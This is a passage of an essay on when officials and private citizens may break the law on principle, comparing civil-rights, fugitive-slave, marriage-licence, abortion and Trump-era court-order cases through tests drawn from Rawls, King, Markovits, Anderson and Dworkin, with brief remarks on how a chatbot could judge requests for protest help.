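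This is a serious problem for tests of manner, because a juror who dislikes a cause may sincerely report that its supporters were threatening. The opposing descriptions of the Cities Church protest may partly reflect this effect, as well as legal strategy. More concrete questions would probably help, because observers have less room to disagree about how long a door stayed shut, or whether anyone touched a patient, than about whether a crowd was intimidating.

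A chatbot asked to help plan a protest can't put even those questions to a witness, because the protest hasn't happened yet. It has to rely on what the person asking for help says, and almost anyone in that position will promise to be peaceful.

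## Officials who defy court rulings

It is usually easy to find out whether a lawbreaker holds public office, whereas almost anyone can promise to protest peacefully. Judge Higginbotham relied on the distinction between officials and private citizens in 1969, when he accused opponents of the civil-rights movement of breaking their oaths of office. One could generalize his point into a rule that private citizens may sometimes break the law on principle, but officials may not use their office to do so. The rule would separate King from Governor Barnett without anyone having to compare their consciences.

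### Why holding office might matter

Officials have powers that private citizens lack. A governor can order soldiers to surround a school, while a student protesting at a lunch counter can only occupy a seat. Concern about such powers also underlies the argument that AI agents in government should follow the law. In *Can Political Institutions Commit Civil Disobedience?*, the political theorist William Scheuerman (2020) argues that political institutions cannot, because the usual conditions, such as nonviolence and respect for law, don't fit a state that claims a monopoly on legitimate coercion.

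Scheuerman was replying to politicians such as Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, who wanted governments to disobey some European Union rules, and to scholars who defend states that break international law to improve it. *Civil Disobedience by States?* (2021) argues, contrary to Scheuerman, that states can commit civil disobedience. The dispute is partly about words, since nobody denies that a governor can break the law for reasons he believes in. Scheuerman thinks that the defenders of state disobedience are really describing lawbreaking by individual officials, and that this probably raises harder problems than lawbreaking by citizens.

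An official's refusal also imposes her conscience on other people. Thoreau's neighbours could go on paying their poll tax when he withheld his, but when a clerk refuses to issue a licence, people who don't share her beliefs have to do without it.

Officials can also resign, and then protest as private citizens. In 1854 a Boston police captain, Joseph Hayes, resigned rather than help return the fugitive Anthony Burns to slavery. In 2015 Linda Barnette, a county clerk in Mississippi, resigned rather than issue marriage licences to same-sex couples. But resignation protects only the official's conscience. After Hayes resigned, soldiers and police still marched Burns to the harbour, and a ship took him back to Virginia.

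Officials often risk less than citizens do. In 1922 Florida's Supreme Court observed that a citizen who breaks a law he thinks unconstitutional acts "at his peril", because he may go to jail if the courts disagree. An official who refuses to carry out such a law usually faces no penalty if he is wrong. The Supreme Court of California quoted this passage approvingly in *Lockyer v. San Francisco* (2004). If the passage is right, Rawls's requirement that lawbreakers accept the penalty means little for officials, who often have no penalty to accept.

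The last argument is that judges depend on other officials to carry out their rulings. If those officials may choose which rulings to follow, a court can no longer settle a dispute between two sides that are both sure they are right.

### Wisconsin and the Fugitive Slave Act

In March 1854 a deputy federal marshal seized Joshua Glover, a fugitive slave living in Racine, Wisconsin, on behalf of the Missouri slaveholder Benjamin Garland. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Ableman v. Booth*, Racine's mayor issued a warrant for Garland's arrest, and a county judge ordered the marshal, Stephen Ableman, to bring Glover before him. A crowd led by the newspaper editor Sherman Booth broke Glover out of a Milwaukee jail before anyone could serve the warrant or the order, and he escaped to Canada.

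Federal authorities arrested Booth for helping Glover escape. A justice of Wisconsin's Supreme Court ordered Ableman to release him, and the full court agreed on the ground that the Fugitive Slave Act was unconstitutional. William Wiecek's *Ableman v. Booth* describes this as the first such ruling by a state court. The US Supreme Court had upheld an earlier fugitive slave law in 1842. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the Wisconsin judges tried to distinguish that ruling by pointing to the new system of commissioners. After a federal jury convicted Booth in 1855, the Wisconsin judges freed him again. When the US Supreme Court ordered the state court to produce the case records, the judges told their clerk not to send them.

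The US Supreme Court decided *Ableman v. Booth* (1859) without the state's cooperation. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that a state court had no more power to release a federal prisoner than to release a foreign government's prisoner. He added that the Constitution fully authorised the Fugitive Slave Act. Wisconsin's legislature responded with a resolution calling the decision void and recommending "positive defiance". The resolution took much of its language from the Kentucky resolutions of the 1790s, which are also part of the tradition behind interposition. But when Booth asked for another writ, the state's judges split evenly, according to the Federal Judicial Center, and federal marshals arrested him again in 1860.

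### Faubus and Barnett

Arkansas officials made similar claims a century later. Gillman, Graber and Whittington, in *Cooper v. Aaron*, describe a state constitutional amendment that required officials to use all legal means against the "unconstitutional" *Brown* decision. In September 1957, a federal judge told Little Rock's school board to go ahead with its plan to admit nine Black students to Central High School. Governor Orval Faubus had already sent the National Guard to the school, saying that he was preventing violence, and the soldiers turned the students away. He withdrew the Guard when the judge ordered him to stop using it against the students, but a mob gathered at the school, and President Dwight Eisenhower sent in the 101st Airborne Division.

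The school board then asked to postpone desegregation for two and a half years because of the turmoil, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused in *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958). According to the American Institute in Taiwan's *Introduction to the Court Opinion on the Cooper v. Aaron Case*, Arkansas had argued that *Brown* did not bind it because it had not been a party to that case, and that a governor had as much power as the Court to interpret the Constitution. All nine justices signed an opinion rejecting these claims. They quoted Taney's warning in *Ableman* about states that resist the Constitution, and so protected Black schoolchildren with a ruling that had helped slave-catchers.

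The Wisconsin and Arkansas cases differ in some respects. Wisconsin's judges had heard legal arguments and given reasons, and the US Supreme Court had not yet ruled on the 1850 Act when they first freed Booth. Governor Faubus used soldiers to obstruct a constitutional ruling the Court had already made. But by 1859 Wisconsin's legislators were rejecting a judgment in their own state's case, while Arkansas officials could at least argue that *Brown* concerned other states' schools. Faubus also obeyed the order addressed to him personally, though he closed Little Rock's high schools the following year.

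Barnett is a clearer case of defiance. In September 1962, after federal courts had ordered the University of Mississippi to admit James Meredith, Barnett invoked interposition and turned Meredith away in person. Five days later he turned him away again, violating an order that named him. An appeals court held Barnett in contempt and threatened to arrest him and fine him $10,000 a day. Burke Marshall had described him as willing to go to jail. But in telephone calls with Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, Barnett asked for a staged show of force that would let him give in without losing face. Meredith enrolled after a riot that killed two people. Barnett never went to jail or paid the fine, and the court dropped its criminal contempt case in 1965.

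### Marriage licences in San Francisco and Kentucky

On 10 February 2004, San Francisco's mayor, Gavin Newsom, asked the county clerk to make marriage licences available to same-sex couples, although California law limited marriage to a man and a woman. No court had struck the law down. Newsom said that it violated the equal protection clause of the state constitution, which he had sworn to uphold. The clerk replaced "bride" and "groom" on the forms with "first applicant" and "second applicant", and warned couples that their marriages might not be recognised outside the city. The city performed about 4,000 of these marriages. According to The Advocate (2004), its lawyers argued that stopping local governments from acting on their own reading of the constitution would undermine a decentralised democracy.

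A local judge refused to halt the weddings immediately, but told the city either to stop or to explain at a later hearing why it had not. On 11 March, the state's Supreme Court ordered the city to stop, and it did. In August, the court ruled unanimously that the officials had exceeded their authority and, by five votes to two, that the marriages were void, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *State's High Court Voids S.F. Same-Sex Marriages*.

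The Supreme Court of California declined to decide whether the marriage law was constitutional. It imagined officials with other politics doing what Newsom had done. One might refuse to enforce restrictions on assault weapons because he thinks they violate the right to bear arms. Another, in a county where domestic partnerships are unpopular, might deny partners the benefits that state law gives them. The court also pointed out that the clerk could have refused one couple a licence and let them sue, as an interracial couple had done in the 1948 case that ended California's ban on interracial marriage. Justice Carlos Moreno added that he might have viewed a single test licence differently. When couples did sue, the same court ruled in 2008 that the marriage law violated the state constitution. Newsom had been right about the constitution, but that does not show that every mayor should act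 on such a belief.

In June 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that states must let same-sex couples marry. Within hours, Kim Davis, the elected clerk of Rowan County, Kentucky, announced that her office would stop issuing marriage licences to anybody. Davis believed her name on the form would endorse marriages her religion rejected, and she turned away opposite-sex couples too because she did not want to discriminate. The governor had told clerks to obey the ruling and suggested that those who couldn't should resign. In *Miller v. Davis* (2015), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky noted that she planned to continue the policy for the three and a half years left in her term. Her lawyers have since called it a temporary pause while she sought a religious accommodation.

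The district court ordered Davis in August to stop applying the policy to the couples who had sued. She kept refusing, and on 3 September the judge jailed her for contempt and extended his order in *Miller v. Davis* to everyone eligible to marry. Her deputies began issuing licences while she was in jail, and the judge released her after five days. In 2016 Kentucky removed clerks' names from the form, and Davis ended her policy. A jury later awarded $50,000 each to David Ermold and David Moore, whom her office had turned away three times. In *David Ermold v. Kim Davis* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld the award because the First Amendment protects private conduct, not the use of state authority. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal that November, according to SCOTUSblog's *Davis v. Ermold* (2025).

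Newsom disobeyed a statute before any court had ruled on it, and the city stopped when the state's highest court told it to. Davis acted after the US Supreme Court had ruled, and then defied an order addressed to her. A rule against disobeying statutes would forbid what both of them did, but a rule against defying court orders would forbid only what Davis did. She still meets more of Rawls's conditions than most officials do, since she acted openly and without violence and went to jail. But her refusal also meant that couples who had broken no law could not get a marriage licence in their own county.

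### Stepping aside, resigning, blocking and defying

Officials who object to a law can do several quite different things about it, and the table gives examples of each from opposing causes.

| What the official does | Example | Example from an opposing cause |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to take part but lets others act | Northern states that kept their own officers out of slave-catching, as an 1842 ruling allowed | North Carolina magistrates who could opt out of performing marriages under a 2015 law |
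| Resigns | Joseph Hayes, Boston, 1854 | Linda Barnette, Mississippi, 2015 |
| Disregards a statute before a court has ruled on it | San Francisco's marriage licences, 2004 | Sheriffs who said they would not enforce Washington State's 2018 gun law |
| Blocks others from acting | Racine's mayor, who issued a warrant for the slaveholder | Faubus's use of the National Guard; Davis's treatment of a willing deputy |
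| Defies a direct order | Wisconsin's Supreme Court, when it withheld its records | Barnett in 1962; Davis after the August injunction |

A third party can tell whether an official has stepped aside or blocked a service by checking whether people entitled to it can still get it, without taking a side on slavery, guns or marriage. One of Davis's six deputies was willing to issue marriage licences, but Davis forbade it because her name and title would still appear on them. Issuing the licences took one deputy about an hour a week, so few couples would have noticed her objection if she had let the willing deputy act.

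Davis said that seven neighbouring counties less than an hour away were issuing licences. The judge replied that some residents could not afford or manage the journey. He also noted that 57 of Kentucky's 120 clerks had asked the governor for a special legislative session about their religious objections. If Davis could refuse, he reasoned, the other 56 could too, and couples in about half the state would have to travel.

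Stepping aside and resigning are the easiest to defend, whatever the cause, because the official gives up a role and nobody else loses a right. Scheuerman makes a related point about "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities. He cites a journalist who observed that these cities tell their employees to follow the law and to cooperate when the federal government issues a warrant. This makes them closer to the Northern states that stayed out of slave-catching than to Wisconsin's judges.

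It is harder to say that blocking others is always wrong. Faubus blocked children entitled to attend a school, and Racine's mayor tried to block a man who wanted to take Glover back to slavery. The two acts are much alike in form, but most people would judge them differently because of what the officials were trying to prevent.

### When the government says it has complied

Barnett and Davis openly defied court orders. In most disputes over court orders since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, his administration has denied disobeying. Trump has said that he obeys the courts and appeals when he loses. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* counted accusations of defiance in about a third of the more than 160 lawsuits against the administration in which a judge had made a substantive ruling. The accusations came from opponents as well as judges, so the count doesn't measure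 how often officials broke an order.

One of the best-known disputes began on 15 March 2025, when the government flew more than 130 Venezuelan men to a prison in El Salvador under the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law. Judge James Boasberg told government lawyers in court that any planes carrying men removed under the act should turn back, then issued a shorter written order against removing them. The planes continued, and the administration argued that only the written order was binding and that it did not apply to men who had already left the country. Boasberg answered that officials had handed the men over to El Salvador hours after he ruled, and in April he found probable cause for criminal contempt.

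By then the Supreme Court had lifted Boasberg's order, ruling that the men should have sued in the districts where the government was holding them. Boasberg held that the government had still been obliged to obey the order while it was in force, citing *Walker v. City of Birmingham*, which upheld King's contempt conviction. The administration called his inquiry an intrusion on the president's powers, and appeals judges halted it twice in 2025.

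The US government admitted that it had deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador by mistake, despite an immigration judge's order against sending him there. In April 2025, the Supreme Court said that the government must "facilitate" his release, but told the trial judge to respect the president's authority over foreign affairs. The administration took "facilitate" to mean that it had to remove obstacles on the American side if El Salvador chose to free him. His lawyers and the trial judge thought it had to do much more. The administration brought him back in June to face smuggling charges, to which he pleaded not guilty.

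In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, Minnesota's chief federal judge, listed 96 court orders in 74 cases that he said ICE had violated since the start of the month. Most of the orders concerned detained immigrants. Government lawyers said the number of petitions had overwhelmed them. Schiltz thought the government had caused this by sending thousands of agents without preparing for the lawsuits that would follow.

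The administration also had grounds to complain about the courts. In June 2025 the Supreme Court agreed that trial judges had probably exceeded their powers by blocking policies nationwide when only some people had sued. But a government that thinks an order goes too far can appeal, as the administration did successfully in that case. The administration's critics worry more that officials will read orders so narrowly, or comply so slowly, that winning in court makes no difference.

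These disputes make the rule against official defiance harder to apply, because someone has to establish what an order required and what officials knew when they acted. But doing so doesn't require a view on immigration, since judges who disagree about deportation can still check facts such as when a plane landed.

### The cost of the rule

A ban on disobedience by officials excludes Barnett and Prince Edward County's night-time grants. It also excludes Faubus if it covers obstructing a court-approved plan as well as defying an order addressed to him. But the officials who carried out Virginia's school closures were obeying state law. To exclude them, the ban would have to require officials to follow the Supreme Court's interpretation of the Constitution even before a court has ruled on their own state's laws. The ban does not apply to private segregationists, so it does not exclude the courteous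 segregationist who holds a sit-in.

It also implies that the Wisconsin judges and Racine's mayor were wrong to use their offices against slavery. Chief Justice Swan of Ohio accepted this consequence in 1859, when he upheld the Fugitive Slave Act as a judge but admitted that he might hide a fugitive himself. His position is consistent, and his party declined to nominate him for another term because of it. But a fugitive in a marshal's custody needed a judge to order his release more than he needed a private citizen to hide him.

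One way to soften the rule is to require officials to obey a court's judgment in a particular case but let them reject its reasoning elsewhere. Abraham Lincoln took this view of *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the 1857 decision on Black citizenship, which also held that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. He accepted that the decision settled Scott's own case, but said he would still vote for such a ban, and he signed one into law in 1862. Arkansas made much the same argument about *Brown*, but the Supreme Court rejected it. Teaching American History's *Cooper v. Aaron* asks whether a court whose interpretations are the supreme law has placed itself above the Constitution. Lincoln didn't always keep to his own distinction, and in 1861 he let the army ignore Taney's order to produce John Merryman, a prisoner suspected of aiding the Confederacy.

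An exception for obviously unconstitutional laws would help little in a case like Wisconsin's. Two of the California justices were willing to excuse officials who defied such laws, but they relied on earlier court decisions or clear constitutional language to decide what was obvious. In the 1850s, the Supreme Court's decisions favoured slaveholders, and the Constitution required the return of fugitives. An exception for grave injustice would cover Wisconsin, but whoever applied it would have to judge the merits of the cause.

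The rule works better as a strong presumption. Gerald Neubauer defends civil disobedience by states, but he wants stricter conditions for states than for citizens because breaches by states do more damage to the legal system. When an official asks someone for help, that person can likewise demand a better reason than she would from a private citizen, and can first ask whether the official could step aside or resign. Stepping aside or resigning would have been good advice for Davis. Racine's mayor could also have stepped aside, but that would not have helped Glover.

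## Exclusion from political voice and harm to other people

Two further tests are whether the people a law burdens had a say in making it, and whether breaking the law violates someone else's rights. Both can be supported by facts that people can check. In 1963, anyone could use the electoral rolls to check whether Alabama kept Black citizens from voting, and it is usually easy to find out whom a blockade would keep out of a building.

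### King's formal tests

Two of the tests of injustice in King's Birmingham letter need no appeal to religion. Under the first, a law is unjust if a majority imposes it on a minority but is not itself bound by it, which King called "difference made legal". Under the second, a law is unjust if the state had denied the vote to the minority it is imposed on.

Boyd (2026), in *Martin Luther King, Jr., Jean-Jacques Rousseau, and Civil Disobedience Reconsidered*, describes these as formal criteria, which concern how people make and apply a law more than whether it matches a higher morality. He suggests that King may have drawn on Rousseau, who held that laws must be general in form and willed by the people they govern. King taught Rousseau in a seminar at Morehouse College in 1961, though Boyd admits that nobody can prove the influence. These criteria gave King a better answer to Kilpatrick than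 conscience did, because an opponent could check whether a law met them.

The first criterion is hard to apply to laws that restrict both groups on paper, such as a bus law that reserves the front seats for white passengers and the back seats for Black passengers. In 1883 the Supreme Court upheld an Alabama law that punished interracial couples more severely than other unmarried couples, reasoning that both partners received the same sentence. Applying the criterion to such laws requires asking whether white legislators would have accepted for themselves the terms they set for Black citizens. The lower funding they gave Black schools suggests that they would not have.

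Other people can use the criterion too. The rich can say that most voters will never pay the top rate of income tax. Southern states complained that the strictest parts of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 applied almost entirely to them. Supporters of abortion rights can say that male legislators who ban abortion impose a burden they will never bear. Ronald Reagan argued the other side in 1980, observing that everyone who favours abortion has already been born.

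The criterion about voting is more exact. Before the Voting Rights Act, about 7% of eligible Black adults in Mississippi were registered to vote, and anyone could have learned in 1960 that the figure was tiny. Enslaved people could not vote anywhere. But taken literally, the criterion would make every law Alabama passed after it disfranchised most Black citizens in 1901 unjust to them, including the law against murder. King did not believe that, since he thought people had a moral duty to obey just laws. Excluding people from the vote weakens their duty to obey a law, but that duty also depends on what the law does to people.

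The criterion applies to the law, so the person who breaks the law need not be the one who lacks a vote. Simeon Bushnell could vote in Ohio, but he could point out that John Price, whom he helped to rescue, had no say in the Fugitive Slave Act. This gives the right result for the Oberlin rescue, but it also allows anyone to claim to act for someone who has no voice.

### Judges, voters and the unborn

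White Southerners replied that they were the ones who had been silenced, because nine unelected judges had overruled the legislatures of a whole region. In March 1956, about a hundred Southern members of Congress signed the Southern Manifesto, which called *Brown* a clear abuse of judicial power.

The complaint had some basis. Constitutional rulings do take questions away from voters, and white people would have been a majority in every Southern state even if everyone had been able to vote. But the men who signed the manifesto still had a political voice despite losing in court. Markovits (2005) notes in *Democratic Disobedience* that Southern Democrats dominated the House Rules Committee and for many years kept civil-rights bills from reaching a vote. The signers also represented electorates from which their states had excluded most Black citizens.

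Opponents of abortion can make a stronger claim on behalf of others. The unborn cannot vote, speak or organise, and depend entirely on what other people decide. Supporters of abortion rights deny that this is the kind of exclusion King described. Alabama stopped adults who were able and eager to vote from registering, and it could have ended the injustice by letting them register, whereas no reform could give a fetus a vote. But newborn babies can't vote either, and both sides agree that the law must protect them. Supporters of abortion rights may answer that a fetus, at least early in pregnancy, does not have a newborn's moral standing, but whether it does is part of the dispute over abortion itself.

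Campaigners for animals and future generations face the same difficulty. A third party can ask excluded people who can speak for themselves whether they object, but when somebody else speaks for the excluded, the third party must first decide whether they are beings whose interests a government must represent.

### Disobedience as a repair for democracy

Another test based on political voice is whether the political process has stopped working. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas defended civil disobedience as "the guardian of legitimacy" in a democracy, though William Smith thinks he doesn't fully explain when it is justified. Markovits offers more definite conditions.

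Markovits starts by asking why people who lose a vote should accept the result. He thinks citizens can come to see even decisions they opposed as partly their own, but only if the process makes them argue, compromise and form coalitions. The institutions that make them do this, such as separate legislative chambers and broad political parties, also slow change, so they can preserve a policy that citizens would no longer choose or keep an issue off the agenda.

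Markovits compares a democracy in this condition to a person who has made a plan and stopped considering alternatives. Planning would be useless if she reconsidered every hour, but sometimes she needs outside pressure to reconsider. He argues that illegal protest can sometimes put that pressure on a democracy, because no political system can provide legal remedies for all the blockages it creates.

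Losing a vote is not enough to justify breaking the law. In the typical justified case, a policy has substantial public support, but no major party adopts it, the mainstream press ignores it and legal protest has made no difference. Markovits's main example is the Vietnam War. In March 1967, 65% of respondents told Gallup that the government was not telling the public all it should about the war. Protesters are justified in forcing a society to reconsider its existing policy, but not in forcing it to change that policy. The justification ends once the public has reconsidered, even if it keeps the policy.

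Massive resistance does not meet these conditions. Governors, senators and newspaper editors constantly argued for segregation. A segregationist could still object that the Supreme Court had taken the question out of politics, and Markovits accepts that such rulings can strengthen the case for disobedience. But Virginia's officials closed schools to get the outcome they wanted. Segregationists also got a long hearing in Congress in 1964, when Southern senators held up the Civil Rights Act from March to June before they lost. After that, even a segregationist whose complaint about procedure had once been fair could no longer make it.

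In a footnote on abortion, Markovits writes that *Roe v. Wade* removed the basic question from the democratic process and that some opponents of the decision broke the law to bring the question back. He adds that the decision may well have been justified overall. On his account, a clinic sit-in in 1988 had a democratic argument in its favour if it aimed to reopen the debate, but not if it aimed only to stop abortions that morning.

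*Dobbs* returned abortion policy to legislatures in 2022, so this defence is now much weaker for blockaders. It also does little for people who break state abortion bans. In 2024, 57% of Florida's voters supported a constitutional right to abortion, less than the 60% the state requires. Markovits would probably call this a defeat rather than a failure of democracy, since he rejects simple majority rule and both sides had campaigned hard.

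The theory is less useful for slavery. Congress spent much of 1850 debating the compromise that included the Fugitive Slave Act, so a farmer in 1851 could not say that politicians had ignored the issue. He could say that enslaved people had taken no part in the debate, but his case for hiding a fugitive would then rest on their exclusion and on what slavery did to them. Markovits accepts that disobedience can be justified by more than the need to repair democracy. He treats the civil-rights protests as a defence of fundamental rights, and thinks they could rightly have continued even if white Americans had openly declared support for segregation.

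### Votes that change nothing

People can have the vote and still have no real voice in politics. In *Responsive Government and Duties of Conscience*, the philosopher Robert Hughes (2014) starts from two duties that can conflict. One is to support laws that serve an important purpose, even if they are partly unjust. The other is not to take part willingly in what one reasonably regards as injustice. If a tax pays for vital services but the government distributes them unfairly, a citizen who withholds the tax may violate the first duty, and one who pays and does nothing violates the second.

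Hughes thinks the solution is to pay while genuinely trying to change the system, so governments must give dissenters a reasonable prospect of eventually succeeding. If an entrenched majority refuses to consider arguments, he says, protest is no more an attempt to change the law than flapping one's arms is an attempt to fly.

Hughes extends this protection to people with mistaken views, as long as the views are sensible. Deciding which views are sensible requires some judgement of their merits. It would be more neutral to look for signs that anyone listened. From 1836 to 1844, the US House of Representatives had rules for setting aside antislavery petitions without discussion. By contrast, Justice Rooke answered sovereign-citizen arguments in a judgment of more than 700 paragraphs, so their supporters can't say that nobody considered them.

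Opponents of abortion in 1988 had a sympathetic president and a reasonable hope that new justices would overturn *Roe*, which they did 34 years later. Whether the political system was responsive enough depends on how much harm the delay did, and the last-resort condition has the same difficulty.

### Who could testify about slavery

In her work on abolition, Elizabeth Anderson focuses more on who could make others listen than on who could vote. In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), she argues that we can recognise moral progress without assuming that present opinion is correct, by examining how people arrived at their beliefs. People with power over others tend to mistake their own interests for what is right, and can go on doing so as long as those under them cannot answer back. When protest, escape or revolt forces the powerful to take account of the people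 they affect, we have more reason to trust the beliefs the powerful then form.

The defence of slavery had an obvious fault by this standard. Southern courts generally did not let Black witnesses testify against white people. Several states made it a crime to teach slaves to read. In 1835, a mob in Charleston burned abolitionist papers taken from the post office.

A farmer in 1851 could have known that testimony was missing and looked for it. Frederick Douglass's account of his life in slavery had come out in 1845. In 1839 Theodore Weld had compiled *American Slavery As It Is*, partly from Southern newspapers, which carried advertisements describing runaways by their scars and brands.

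Anderson's approach seems the most useful version of the voice test because it requires so little prior agreement. A slaveholder who claimed that his slaves were content had already conceded that their feelings mattered, so he could not reasonably refuse to let them speak. The approach also counts against Virginia's legislature, which tried in 1956 to cripple the organisation that was bringing Black parents' complaints to court.

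Suppressing testimony does not prove that a belief is false. Some slaveholders also based their defense of slavery on scripture or property rights and cared little whether slaves were content. The approach also gives no clear answer on abortion. Each side accuses the other of ignoring evidence, either about fetal development or about what unwanted pregnancy does to women. Women who regret an abortion and women who are grateful for one both speak publicly, and the unborn can't testify for either side.

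### The girl at the school door

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin approached the problem by considering the people whom disobedience harms. In "On Not Prosecuting Civil Disobedience" (1968), he rejected the view that the government must prosecute everyone who breaks the draft laws out of conscience. He wrote that no society could tolerate all disobedience, but that there was no evidence that society would collapse if it tolerated some. He then had to explain why the same tolerance should not extend to segregationists.

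Dworkin explains this in the longer version of the essay, in his book *Taking Rights Seriously*. Some laws, such as those against assault, reflect a judgement that individuals have a moral right not to suffer a particular harm. Others, such as technical rules against monopolies, mainly serve a policy. Dworkin accepted that many segregationists sincerely believed the civil-rights laws were unconstitutional, and he thought their view arguable, though unconvincing. But the civil-rights laws recognised that Black people had a right as individuals not to be segregated, so if the state fails to prosecute a man who blocks a school door, it violates the rights of the girl he keeps out.

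Draft resistance also affects other people, since the army may call up someone else sooner. Dworkin replied that nobody has a moral right to a particular place in the order of call-up. If people had such a right, choosing conscripts by lottery would be outrageous. He concluded that the government should not have prosecuted Benjamin Spock and four other men for encouraging resistance to the draft.

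Dworkin's distinction applies to acts, whatever cause they serve. The courteous segregationist has a fair claim to leniency if he sits in the road near an integrated school and delays some traffic without violating any pupil's rights. He loses that claim if he blocks the school's doorway, however polite he is. Similarly, someone who trespasses on a clinic's lawn to pray interferes less with patients than someone who chains himself across the entrance.

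Dworkin's 1968 argument relies on rights that the law already recognises, and in 1851 the law recognised a slaveholder's right to recover a fugitive slave. Under his argument, hiding the fugitive would therefore violate an individual's rights and be the kind of offence that deserves least tolerance. Dworkin was writing about the United States of his own time, but a test for principled lawbreaking needs to work for 1851 as well.

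### Rights that the law does not recognise

Dworkin's "Taking Rights Seriously", published in The New York Review of Books in December 1970, supplied much of what was missing. He argued that people have moral rights against their government whether or not the law recognises them, and may break a law that wrongly invades those rights. He called the idea of a right to follow one's conscience "a red herring", because people can have a right to do things their conscience does not require, and their conscience can demand things they have no right to do. He also held that people exercising their rights against the government must not violate the rights of others.

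Dworkin also held that a competing right must be something an individual could demand for herself even if most people disagreed. Protection from assault qualifies, but a Chicago resident's wish for quiet streets does not. A majority's supposed right to have all its laws obeyed does not qualify either, because it would cancel every right that people hold against the majority.

On this account, a slaveholder's legal title doesn't settle whether he has a moral right to recover a fugitive. To show that he doesn't, Dworkin could appeal to human dignity and the equal concern a government owes its citizens, the two ideas on which he based rights in general. In a 1971 exchange of letters, Dietl and McClellan objected that Dworkin had given no criterion for identifying a basic right, and so could not answer a "rich bigot" who treated his property and freedom of association as basic. Dworkin answered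 that human dignity may require free expression without requiring freedom to acquire wealth. That view is reasonable, but it won't persuade someone who disagrees about what dignity requires.

Dworkin had already admitted that this kind of judgement is necessary. He wrote that when a Southerner's claim to freedom of association conflicts with a Black person's claim to equal education, the government can only "estimate the merits of the competing claims, and act on its estimate".

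### When the rights are less disputed than the cause

The harm test therefore depends on a prior view of who has rights and what those rights are. The test is not always circular, because people who disagree about a cause may still agree about the relevant rights.

Almost everyone agrees that a creditor has a right to be repaid money that someone freely borrowed. So a third party can refuse to help a sovereign citizen avoid repaying a debt without settling any deep question about rights.

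Segregationists also professed to accept some of the rights they violated. Their official doctrine was that Black children should have separate but equal schools. When Prince Edward County closed its public schools and helped white families pay for private ones, it left Black children with no schools. A sincere believer in separate but equal education should have objected too.

In *A Horrible Fascination*, the legal historian Anders Walker describes how Southern segregationists answered *Brown*'s concern for children's psychological development by claiming that the races had different cultures and that integration would harm white children. The claim of harm was partly empirical, and people could compare it with what happened in schools outside the South that Black and white children already attended together. An objection to white children making Black friends instead assumes that such friendships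 are bad.

The sit-ins are less straightforward, because a shopkeeper has a right to decide who enters his shop, and the students occupied seats he wanted for other people. But he had opened the shop to the public. In Greensboro, Woolworth's sold the students goods at other counters and then refused to serve them coffee. Segregation shut the students out of ordinary public life, which was a greater harm than the loss of some trade for an afternoon. One can accept the shopkeeper's property rights and still doubt that they allowed him to exclude customers because of their race.

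The judgement about slavery was more controversial. In 1851 the two sides disagreed about whether a Black person had a right to freedom that overrode an owner's claim, and the farmer had to take a side. But he could start from the right to freedom that slaveholders claimed for themselves. They had to explain why the people they enslaved lacked this right, and they often said that Black people were inferior or better off in slavery. Douglass's book was evidence against both claims.

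No such starting point resolves the central disagreement over abortion. Both sides agree that patients have a right to bodily safety, but they disagree about whether another being with a right to life is present and whether such a right could require a woman to continue a pregnancy. Stopping a patient may save a life if the blockaders are right, but it prevents her from making a decision about her own body if their opponents are. A third party has to answer those questions to say which side's lawbreaking wrongs someone.

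Counting only beings whose rights everyone accepts would decide disputed questions in advance, because anyone could exclude a being by denying its rights. In 1851, this rule would have let slaveholders veto the rights of the people they owned. Counting every being for whom someone claims rights would also prejudge these questions, since the test would then treat the unborn and farm animals as having the rights their advocates claim for them.

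### How far the two tests sort the cases

The table applies both tests to the main cases and to some related acts.

| Act | Were people affected by the law excluded from politics? | Does the act violate other people's rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a fugitive slave | Yes, completely | No, unless one person can rightfully own another |
| Lunch-counter sit-in | Yes, across much of the South | At most, it briefly interferes with the shopkeeper's property rights |
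| Closing Prince Edward's schools | Not the white residents who chose closure | Yes, Black children's right to an education |
| Blocking a Black pupil from an integrated school | Not the white Southerners who objected | Yes, the pupil's |
| Courteous segregationist's sit-in in the road | Not the segregationist | No, if the school stays open and accessible |
| Clinic blockade | Not the blockaders; people dispute whether the unborn count as excluded | It obstructs patients; people dispute whether protecting the unborn could justify this |
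| Helping a patient end a pregnancy where state law bans it | Usually not adult patients, who can vote | People dispute whether the unborn have rights that this violates |
| Sovereign citizen's refusal to pay a debt | Generally no | Yes, the creditor's |

The tests of political exclusion and harm to others both favour the students over the man who blocks the school door, however polite he is. They also favour someone who hides a fugitive, even though that person fails a test of openness. The courteous segregationist in the road passed every test of manner, and the harm test alone would not separate him from the students. He differs from them because he already had a political voice.

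Requiring every act of disobedience to pass both tests would be too strict. Voters sometimes have good reason to break a law that affects only other voters, especially if a majority refuses to listen to them. Many men subject to the draft in 1968 were too young to vote, but it would be strange if they lost their claim to follow their conscience when they turned twenty-one. The more an act harms other people, the more reason there is to ask whether the lawbreakers had any other way to be heard.

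The two abortion cases depend on the same unanswered question, which is whether the unborn have moral standing. Someone who treats the unborn as people without a political voice when judging a blockade must also consider the harm to them when a patient asks for illegal help to end a pregnancy. Someone who rejects that view in the patient's case cannot use it to excuse a blockade. For a third party who leaves the question open, these tests don't fully settle either case.

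## Treating all causes alike or judging their merits

Every test so far either accepts the courteous segregationist, rejects people who hid fugitive slaves, or requires someone to decide what rights people have. A third party who stops looking for a better test can refuse to support any principled lawbreaking, respect everyone's right to engage in it, or support only the causes she judges just. Ronald Dworkin proposed another option, which is to consider what kind of conviction a lawbreaker has but not whether it is correct.

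### The case for forbidding it

Abe Fortas, a justice of the US Supreme Court, published a well-known defence of obeying the law in 1968, after speaking trips to college campuses that he said "got me scared". He sympathised with many of the protesters, and a year earlier he had dissented when the Court upheld King's contempt conviction. But he thought good motives give nobody immunity. In a passage quoted in Time's *Activist Fortas*, he wrote that a dissenter may be "right in the eyes of history or morality or philosophy" and still not be entitled to choose which laws to obey.

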